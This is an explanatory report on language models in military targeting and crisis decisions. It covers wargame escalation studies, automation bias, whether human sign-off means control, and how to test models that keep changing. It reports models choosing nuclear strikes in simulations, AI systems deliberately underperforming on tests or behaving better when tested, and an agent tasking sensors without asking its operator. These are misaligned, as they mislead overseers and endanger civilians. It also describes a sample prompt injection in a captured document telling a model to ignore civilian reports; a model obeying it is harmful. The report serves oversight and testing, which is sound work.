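GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in those scenarios. But the change is large enough that a test without a deadline would be a poor basis for trusting the model in a crisis with one.

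### Reducing escalation with fifty words

Elbaum and Panter argue that such results have caused too much alarm. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, and tried changes that an officer with no technical background could make. They ran ten games with each change and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

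| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted responses | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The de-escalation request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and it cut the number of nuclear attacks from roughly six across the ten original games to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. They argue that governments will use the models anyway, so researchers should concentrate on how to set them up.

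The experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, though their final score was about 40% lower than before. The size of the effect is also a warning, because if fifty words can reduce escalation this much, fifty other words can probably increase it. The summary of research, which most resembles the doctrine a real staff might supply, had the least effect.

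Lower temperature may have reduced escalation because it makes a model's most probable choice even more likely, and the aggressive options were less probable. If a deadline or a desperate position makes a nuclear strike the most probable choice, the same setting would make the strike even more likely. Elbaum and Panter tested only the neutral starting scenario, not the versions that began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

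They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. They note that some escalation is desirable in a real conflict. A model that always advised restraint would get a low escalation score but could still be a bad adviser.

### From a game to a headquarters

In the simulated wars, a model's choice takes effect immediately, whereas a real headquarters has planners, lawyers and a commander who can reject it. Elbaum and Panter expect that models won't make all the decisions on their own, and they suggest including people at critical moments in future simulations. Jensen and colleagues reply that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers. On their escalation questions, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but most recommended nuclear threats far more often, up to 22% for GLM. They worry that such advice would make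 nuclear threats seem normal.

Half of the actions on the menus in Drinkall's study were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged aggression. No real planning tool would list a refugee camp as a target. In practice, a camp is more likely to be struck because a database lists it as something else, and the games did not test this.

The simulations also used old models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were well behind the best available models by the time Drinkall's study appeared, and none of the simulations used the models that led the rankings in late 2026. Drinkall argues that biases are difficult to remove from a trained model, so the risks could plausibly survive retraining for military use, but the simulations didn't test this. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs separate testing.

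Human officers might do no better than the models. Neither Drinkall's study nor the nuclear benchmark includes a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree so sharply about these scenarios that a fair baseline would need a large and varied group. But they cite earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict and found that the models could be more aggressive.

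GPT-5.2 was tested in both Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of the games, but nuclear use appeared in under 2% of answers in the benchmark. The games gave it more opportunities, with about 16 turns on average, but this probably explains only part of the gap, since a 2% chance on each of 16 turns would lead to nuclear use in only about 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest presumably comes from the set-up, since the games had an opponent, a winner and sometimes a deadline, while the benchmark involved a single request for advice.

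These studies are therefore weak evidence of how often a real headquarters would receive unlawful or reckless advice, but much better evidence that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't carry over to another. For the same reason, a reassuring score from a single test deserves little weight.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a well-measured error rate is easy to misread when targets are rare. Suppose that a model labels 10,000 objects in drone video of a district and that only 100 of them are military. It finds 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

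false alarms = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

share of flags that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 32%.

Two out of every three flags are wrong, even though the model labelled 98% of the objects correctly. Civilian objects far outnumber real targets, so even a small error rate on civilian objects produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

The same model would look far better on a test range where half of the objects were military:

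| Military objects among 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |

A company could truthfully advertise the 98% in the top row, even though a unit using the model in a town would get the 32% in the bottom row. Users can therefore learn little from an error rate without an estimate of how common real targets are where they will use the model. The false alarms could include buses, farm vehicles and ambulances, which models have confused with targets in Vals AI's staged drone images.

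A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more military objects. If a higher threshold halved the false alarm rate to 1% but the model found only 80 of the 100 military objects, it would raise 99 false alarms and 45% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss 20 military objects instead of five.

A second, independent check is more effective. If another sensor confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 10% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 20 false ones remain, so 82% are correct. But the second check has to examine the object itself. A language model that reads only the detector's text output, as in the earlier convoy example, would probably pass most of the 198 false alarms on to the staff.

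## Does a human who approves the output control the decision?

US military leaders have repeatedly said that people, not AI, will remain the final decision-makers on strikes, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the main attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the outlet that the important distinction is between AI that supports those steps and AI that controls them. His test is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". Approval alone doesn't meet that test, because a person can approve an output without judging it.

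Critics usually argue that even if a person approves each strike, the approval can be a formality, because a model selects what the person sees, the person has too little time or access to check it, and people tend to accept fluent advice anyway. The approval can be a formality even if some of these claims are false. If a model leaves out something important, the reviewer will miss it whether they couldn't check or just didn't. But a reviewer who can check, and does, has real control over that decision, even if a model wrote the whole file.

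### What the reviewer sees

Any summary leaves things out, so the claim about selection is true almost by definition. In the depot case, the summary omitted one report about a food charity. But human staffs also select, often because they run out of time. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. An officer who has read ten of the forty depot reports may know less than one who has read a model's summary of all forty, even if the summary omits the charity report.

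An analyst and a model differ more when somebody asks about an omission. An analyst can say which reports they opened and why one seemed too old to matter. A model will also produce a reason, but that reason is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the omission. According to a 2024 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the "black-box problem" makes it impossible for people to properly understand how these systems reach their decisions.

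A reviewer can check the claims in a summary without understanding the model that wrote it. If they doubt that the warehouses held shells in spring, for example, they can open the cited report. Not understanding the model matters a great deal more for information the summary leaves out, because there is no citation to follow.

Reviewers may also have the same blind spot as the model. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which US Army strategists in training drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack with the help of Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran on GPT-4o. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator, who had seen student papers drop the subject once it faded from the news, noticed the omission.

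One exercise is weak evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative models can't reason about situations without precedent. A student who had asked about regional effects might well have seen Taiwan in the first line of the answer. But nobody asked, and a model that mostly answers the question it is given can't be relied on to raise issues its users haven't thought of.

### How many minutes per target?

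Suppose that 20 reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day. Together they have

20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of review a day.

The table divides those minutes among different numbers of targets. The last column shows the time available for each report if every target has a file of forty reports, as the depot does.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average for the Iran campaign) | 84 | 126 |
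| 500 | 57.6 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 5.8 | 9 |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, an average of 500 a day. The reported total for the first day in Iran was 1,000 targets, and some accounts put Maven's daily capacity with an LLM at 5,000.

The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption based on the rough size of the Maven cell in the XVIII Airborne Corps's exercises, not a count of the people who reviewed targets in Iran. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If the cell has only 20 people in total, working twelve-hour shifts, ten are on duty at a time, and the time per target falls to 14.4 minutes at 1,000 targets a day and under three minutes at 5,000. With 200 people on duty, each target would get almost five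 hours at 1,000 a day and nearly an hour at 5,000. A fast campaign therefore doesn't have to mean superficial review, but longer reviews require more people, and one of Maven's main selling points is that it needs fewer.

The work is also less even than an average suggests. Staffs had probably watched many of the first day's sites for years. If 800 of 1,000 targets needed only five minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed, the other 200 could have about two hours each. Spending less time on familiar sites seems sensible, but it is risky when an entry may be out of date. The school in Minab was also an old entry, and somebody needed to ask whether anything had changed there.

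The information reviewers have matters as much as the time they have. A reviewer who spends three minutes comparing two satellite photographs taken on different dates may learn more than one who spends two hours with an old label. Nobody reads the file at nine seconds per report, but even with two minutes, a reviewer could read most of it and still approve a bad target because the file was wrong.

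Some reports from Gaza describe much shorter reviews. Responsible Statecraft, relying on +972 Magazine, says that approval there amounted to a few seconds of "rubber-stamping". But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of people having only seconds to decide on targets from Israel's Lavender system were likely incorrect, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels human commanders had accepted.

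The footnote cites a single newspaper investigation, so it doesn't settle the matter. If the investigation is right, the most important decision was the choice of a threshold, which determined how many doubtful names reached a reviewer. The person who made that choice was not the person who approved the individual strike.

### Do people defer to software?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on this in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries a series of aircraft pictures and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane was friendly or hostile. A "team member", described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their answer.

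People changed their decision after receiving advice 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI. The predicted chance of changing was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a familiar pattern in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve is fairly shallow, though, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice pictures, hardly better than chance, so many of them had good reason to accept help. People changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less information, and this effect may be more relevant to a headquarters.

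In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier pictures, in which participants could confirm the right answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the survey participants in 9.0%.

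Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets therefore followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though they could see the right answer in the picture.

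The study also measured algorithm aversion, which is the rejection of good advice because it comes from software. It reported rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but both figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easier trials in which cadets got any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 44% ≈ 519). The rejections therefore seem to include many cases in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

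Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when they were told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. An officer who oversells a new tool to a staff could presumably get the same response.

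Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also did much better on the practice pictures (77% correct, against 52% for the public), but the gap in results remains after adjusting for practice scores.

Judging these pictures is very different from reviewing an LLM's summary of a target. Participants received a single identification rather than three well-written pages, had the evidence in front of them, and had no superior officer waiting for an answer. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people notice what an adviser leaves out, which is probably the larger danger with generative models.

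Better software could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An invented example shows how this complicates the official position. Suppose a tool gets 10% of targets wrong and reviewers, who expect mistakes, catch 60% of them. About 4% of the approved list is then wrong. A better tool gets only 2% wrong, but its reviewers check less carefully and catch only 10% of the errors, so about 1.8% of the approved list is wrong.

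Civilians are safer with the second arrangement, but the human check in it does almost nothing. A military that described it as human control would be claiming control it no longer had.

### "The machine said it was okay"

The closest evidence on officers working with an actual language model comes from a wargame that Wilcox and Metcalf observed at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team, drawn from a course for theatre army staff, could use a language model tool called Donovan. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

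The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the team realised it wouldn't work, and even then one member answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team's fixation on the first plan stifled other ideas, delayed needed changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The team did find the flaw, and only one member is on record as deferring to the software. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and they describe no comparison team that started with a colleague's flawed plan, which might have been just as hard to abandon. In their other exercise, by contrast, the strategists who forgot about Taiwan finished with a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they plainly felt free to reject it.

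Even so, the thirty minutes is slightly longer than the entire review time per target in the calculation above, at 1,000 targets a day.

### The argument against relying on approval of AI agents

In all of these studies, a person receives advice and then judges it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that with AI agents, most of the judging is over by the time the advice arrives. The argument concerns agents that combine drone video, radar, intercepts and written reports into one picture of the battlefield, a task called data fusion.

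Older fusion software applies rules that people wrote or trained into it beforehand, such as an alert when something crosses a perimeter. An agent could decide much more on its own. If a radar measures a truck's speed at 45 mph and a camera measures it at 38, the agent decides whether there is one truck or two. If the picture is unclear, it can send another sensor to look without asking the operator. If it is ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it breaks the order into smaller tasks and reorders them when a new aircraft appears. It also stores past observations, so if it has recorded that tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a less certain match the next time.

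Each of these abilities is useful, and each moves a choice from a person to the software. Even the choice of when to consult a human may move, because the LLM would have to interpret a written rule such as "ask if uncertain".

People disagree about what human control requires, but Davidovic then proposes a minimum standard that somebody's judgment should be part of the explanation of why one target was struck and not another. Much of that explanation lies in the data used to identify the target. If an AI agent chose and interpreted the data, the approving officer's judgment explains very little, and the standard isn't met.

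A person who approves an AI system's output is in a similar position to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer's account. The police officer reports that the accused was seen nearby and owns the kind of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video that supports the accused's alibi. The prosecutor files charges in good faith. Most people would attribute the charging of an innocent person to what the police officer left out, not to the prosecutor. In a shorter version for the auditing firm BABL AI, Davidovic writes that "the button-press is not where the decision was made" when an officer authorises a strike.

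Davidovic also answers two defences of present policy. The first is that engineers and testers exercise human judgment before anyone uses the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent that keeps revising its tasks and memory may do things that neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions can explain. The second defence is that a person can supervise the agent on the loop. But nobody could follow that many small decisions as they happen, so the supervisor would need another AI system to watch the agent, and that system would also be interpreting.

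The prosecutor analogy is persuasive partly because the prosecutor had no way to see the video. With the whole police file and an afternoon to read it, the prosecutor would again control the decision to charge. To that extent, the problem is a lack of access and time, which armies can do something about. The problem gets harder to solve as the file grows, and with hundreds of live sensor feeds there may be no complete file that a person could read.

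The argument also seems to apply to human staffs. A commander in 2003 relied on a picture of the situation that some 2,000 other people had put together. Davidovic could reply that in 2003 a person at least made each choice, and investigators could question that person and hold them responsible. That is a good reply, but it changes the complaint to one that nobody made the judgment, which giving the approving officer more time would only partly fix.

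Engineers can also limit how much an agent decides. They can write ordinary code that blocks a target from being passed on until a named person has opened certain documents, regardless of how the LLM interprets its instructions. Davidovic recommends keeping parts of the control software outside the model's control for this reason. These fixed checks don't limit the many choices an agent makes between them.

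It is uncertain how far this describes current practice. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the defence company Anduril, but Davidovic finds no public evidence that it runs on an LLM agent. However, the Department of Defense's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the argument at least addresses something the department wants.

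Davidovic objects to only some military uses of AI, and accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of software that recognises objects in images. But for agents that do data fusion, Davidovic regards a final human sign-off as "window dressing" that draws attention away from better testing and technical limits. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic, even though it would be the obvious conclusion.

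### People without the software

One reply to the critics is that people under pressure make terrible decisions on their own, sometimes by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgment.

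The history of the Patriot air defence system shows the opposite problem. In 2003, its automated tracking and identification failed, leading to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the military's habit of leaving the system on its automated settings contributed. Telling crews to trust the software more might have prevented the first disaster and made the Patriot accidents more likely. In each case, the crew had no way of knowing at the time whether to trust that particular output.

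Another reply is that faster analysis leaves more time for checking. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, proponents often say that AI tools can give commanders a better picture of the situation and reduce their mental burden. Votel supports using AI in target selection for much the same reason.

Somebody has to decide how to spend the time that software saves. Suppose a staff spends 60 minutes gathering material on a target and another 10 checking it. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the staff can check each target for 65 minutes at the old pace, or keep the ten-minute check and get through more than four times as many targets. A commander who is losing soldiers to enemy artillery has strong reasons to prefer more targets. The part of Stanley's declaration that Task & Purpose quotes gives figures for munitions, targets and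 hours, but not for review time.

### The congressional hearing of September 2026

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, said on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), cited growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

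The commission listed five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Department of Defense or a company that supplies its models, so the official position had no institutional defender there. Serving and retired commanders make most of the public case for it.

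In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Brown's organisation, Human Rights Watch, had already called for an immediate moratorium on any use of AI, including generative models, as "the basis for targeting decisions" until states put rules and guarantees in place. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, also from June, warns that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks in ways that create new risks for accountability.

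A moratorium would end rubber-stamped target lists if armies obeyed it, but it would also return analysts to the position Votel describes, with more information than they can read. Much would also depend on how armies interpreted the words "the basis". A staff that used an LLM to condense forty reports and then had a person choose the target could say in good faith that the model wasn't the basis of the decision, even though the charity would still be missing from the summary.

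### What would make approval substantive?

Reviewers need access to the sources, including those the model didn't use. In the depot case, the screen could easily list all forty reports by title and date and highlight any that the summary doesn't cite. A reviewer with five minutes couldn't read them all, but could notice from the titles that the summary left out a report about a charity renting the fourth warehouse.

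Reviewers also need to know how uncertain the answer is, in a form they can use. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional scene in which a system reports a drone attack with 98.7% confidence and gives an officer 60 seconds to authorise a response. Jamming has cut her off from anyone who could confirm the attack. The percentage helps her little unless she knows how often such alerts have been right. A note such as "Two reports, the newer one eight months old, and no recent photograph" would be more helpful, because a reviewer would then know what to look for.

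Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people verify the output independently. The review also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so longer explanations from the model may not help.

A commander can protect reviewing time by setting a minimum per target and letting it limit the pace of approvals. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock and at least 30 minutes per target, a headquarters can approve no more than 960 targets a day. To approve more, someone has to add reviewers or openly lower the minimum, and that decision can be traced to a named person.

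Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before putting it to a model, and to see models fail in exercises before relying on them in operations. This advice fits their wargame, where the trouble began with the model's first suggestion. Such training has limits if the institution encourages overreliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not a biased operator.

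Reviewers must also be able to refuse approval without being treated as obstacles. Before the Minab strike, according to CNN's sources, officials bypassed calls for a recheck. A written right of refusal is easy to grant and easy to test in an exercise. For example, a commander could add 20 false targets to a list of several hundred. If reviewers approve 18 of them, they either can't recognize false targets or don't feel able to reject them, and interviews afterwards could establish which.

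Nobody can verify any of this after a real strike without records of what the model produced, which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed. The department has had trouble establishing even whether AI was used. When the United States was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said this was not possible to determine, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

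## How can a model that keeps changing be tested before use?

Armed forces use a formal process called test and evaluation to find out whether a system works and is safe enough to field. Engineers developed this process for weapons that do one job and keep the same design for years. A general-purpose language model does many jobs, and its developer may replace it within months. Testers can still learn a good deal about such a model, but only for a particular use, and their findings become less reliable with every update.

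### From requirement to fielding

An army that wants a new anti-tank missile first writes a requirement, for example that the missile must hit a moving tank at four kilometres on 90% of shots. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines three kinds of tests that follow. In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the government try out the design before production begins. In operational testing, the government checks whether the missile is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how lethal a weapon is, or how well a vehicle or aircraft survives a hit. Officials then decide whether to buy the missile in quantity and field it.

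The process is slow. GAO found that 79 major US programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability. But the trial results stay valid because later missiles have the same design as those tested. If the manufacturer changes the seeker, testers know roughly which firings to repeat.

A language model has no single job that a requirement could describe, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on others. Testers can't list every possible input either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. There are also too many combinations of range and wind to test a missile in all of them, but its behaviour mostly changes smoothly between them, so hits at three and five kilometres are evidence that it will hit at four. Language models are less predictable. In the nuclear benchmark, one model's answers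 depended on the order of the options.

The practical solution is to test one use at a time. In the depot case, the requirement might be that no more than one file in 1,000 has a summary that leaves out a report that would change the estimate of civilian harm.

### Three thousand clean trials

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

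(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, about 4,700 with one failure, or about 6,300 with two. This standard is not especially strict. Across the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, it would allow about 13 files with a decisive report missing.

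Generating 3,000 summaries is easy, but grading them is slow. If an expert needs an hour to compare each summary with its forty reports, grading them all would take about 18 people working full-time for a month. Another LLM could do the grading, as in the MA-Bench test of mission analysis, but its mistakes would then affect the result. If it misses half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures are evidence only of a failure rate below 1 in 500.

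The trials also have to be separate cases. A hundred summaries of each of 30 files make 3,000 summaries, but if omissions depend mostly on the file, they count as closer to 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10%.

Finally, the bound holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Old exercise files tend to be tidy. In the first week of a war, reports contradict each other, some arrive half-translated, and officers want the summary immediately. Three thousand trials without an error on tidy files don't establish how reliable the model will be under those conditions. Time pressure can also change a model's behavior. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's simulated crises once there was a deadline, which trials without one would not have revealed.

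### What an update does to the evidence

When the developer replaces the model, the 3,000 trials were all run on a version no longer in use. They still have some value because the new version may behave much like the old one, but somebody has to check how much has changed.

One way is to run the same 3,000 files through both the old and new versions. Suppose the summaries agree in substance on 98% of the files. The old bound of 0.1% still applies to those files. Until someone checks the other 2%, the new version could be wrong on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. Experts need to grade only the 60 summaries that changed. If all 60 are sound, the failure rate among them is probably below 5% (3/60), which adds at most 0.1% to the total (5% of 2%).

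The new bound is therefore roughly 0.2%, and establishing it takes 60 hours of expert work instead of 3,000. That is a good trade, but the bound rises with each update. After five updates handled this way, it would be about 0.6%, and the testers would need fresh trials. The method also needs a reliable way to decide whether two differently worded summaries agree, which is harder for prose than for coordinates.

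New instructions, a different collection of documents or another temperature setting can alter the output, just as a new model can. Elbaum and Panter changed a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis with fewer than fifty words. A change of supplier is a much larger change. Vincent reported in September that the department was about to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Testers could reuse their questions on the replacements, but they would have to grade all the answers again.

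### Benchmarks, attacks and trials with officers

A task-specific benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers or a marking scheme. Its main advantage is that testers can run it overnight on every new version and see what has got worse. It can't show how the model handles cases unlike those in the set, or what officers do with the output.

Scores can also rise without the model becoming more capable if the test questions appear in its training text. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes one remedy, a service from the US standards agency that grades models on exclusive data. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the Department of Defense for relying on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department run its own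 tests of mission-specific abilities and continue them after purchase.

A model's test score is more informative when compared with a human score on the same task. In evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent public figures. They measure object identification, so they are little help in judging the language model's summaries, and the software may have improved since.

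In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make the model fail. For example, a tester might use prompt injection, planting an instruction in a captured document for the model to ignore all reports about civilians. One success proves that the weakness exists, but testers choose the hardest inputs they can think of, so their results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. A week without a success may only mean that the testers missed attacks an enemy will find.

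Both methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in use. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AI systems have sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests. A model that can recognise a test could also behave better during the test than in use, so test files should be hard to tell apart from real ones.

Neither method involves the officer who will use the output. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, treats thinking in an AI-enabled headquarters as a property of the whole system of people and machines, not the sum of what each one knows. A tester who accepts this view would test the model and its users together.

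For instance, testers could delete the charity report from 100 summaries and count how many of the omissions reviewers catch. If they catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. At 60%, if the model drops a decisive report from 0.25% of files, only 0.1% of files would reach the commander with an unnoticed gap. Testers would then need 1,200 trials without a failure to show that the model's own failure rate is at most 0.25%, instead of 3,000 to show that it is at most 0.1%. This benefit disappears if reviewers stop checking once they trust the model, and a week-long trial is too short to reveal that.

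### Learning from real use

A headquarters can also introduce a model in stages. At first, analysts might compare its summaries with their own, without anyone acting on the model's versions. A few units could then use it on low-risk files, and later more units on harder ones. This exposes the model to real reports while limiting the damage it can do. However, a small group of users may never encounter an error that occurs once in 10,000 files, and a year of success in peacetime is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a war. The department opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce at once rather than in stages, though only for unclassified work.

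Once a model is in wide use, people give it more prompts in a week than testers could in a year, and experts can audit a random sample of its outputs. If they grade 300 randomly chosen summaries each month and find none with a serious omission, the rate of such omissions that month was probably below 1%. Relying on user complaints works much less well, because users are unlikely to notice that a summary left out a report they didn't know existed. Even a good audit finds errors only after they have happened, and by then one of them may have contributed to a strike.

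*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal to make some monitoring compulsory. Companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days, and security incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Department of Defense was still accurate. The bill is mainly about security. A company may never learn that its model omitted a report from a classified file, so the department would still need to do its own audits.

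A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and sets out the support for each step. A safety case for the depot summaries might claim that fewer than one file in 1,000 reaches a commander with a decisive report missing. This claim would rest on the benchmark result, the reviewers' catch rate and the assumption that real files resemble the test files. When the developer updates the model, officials can see which steps no longer hold.

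A safety case is only as good as its evidence, and a company that wants a contract can write a persuasive one, so someone independent has to look for its flaws. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that defence AI must meet established assurance frameworks, and accuses AI developers of substituting vaguer ideas of safety. Holding language models to the strictest of these standards would be difficult, because demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Engineers of older safety-critical systems make up for limited testing partly by analysing designs that are simple enough to understand, which they can't yet do with an LLM.

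### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and evaluation, contracting and data sharing among the "blockers" to fast fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. The September rules on reviewing AI-generated code are department policy, so the board could presumably waive at least some of them.

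Thirty days is just long enough for the 18 graders to finish their 3,000 summaries, for one use of one model.

Hegseth's reason is that the United States is in a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". Delay does have drawbacks. GAO, which does not oppose testing, has written that every month's delay in a weapons programme leaves troops relying on ageing equipment for longer.

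The same can be true of models. If the current model leaves a decisive report out of its summaries for 4% of files and its successor does so for 2%, a headquarters that handles 1,000 files a month gets 20 more bad summaries for every month it waits. This assumes that the successor is better at the task, which a test would establish. Newer models sometimes aren't better. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor. The case for adopting new models quickly is also much stronger for travel forms than for target files, but the 30-day goal doesn't distinguish between them.

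The strategy does call for testing through continuous experiments, in which operators try new tools and give feedback within days, much as in a staged release. But its measures of progress are speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and mission impact, and a team could do well on the first three with a model that is often wrong.

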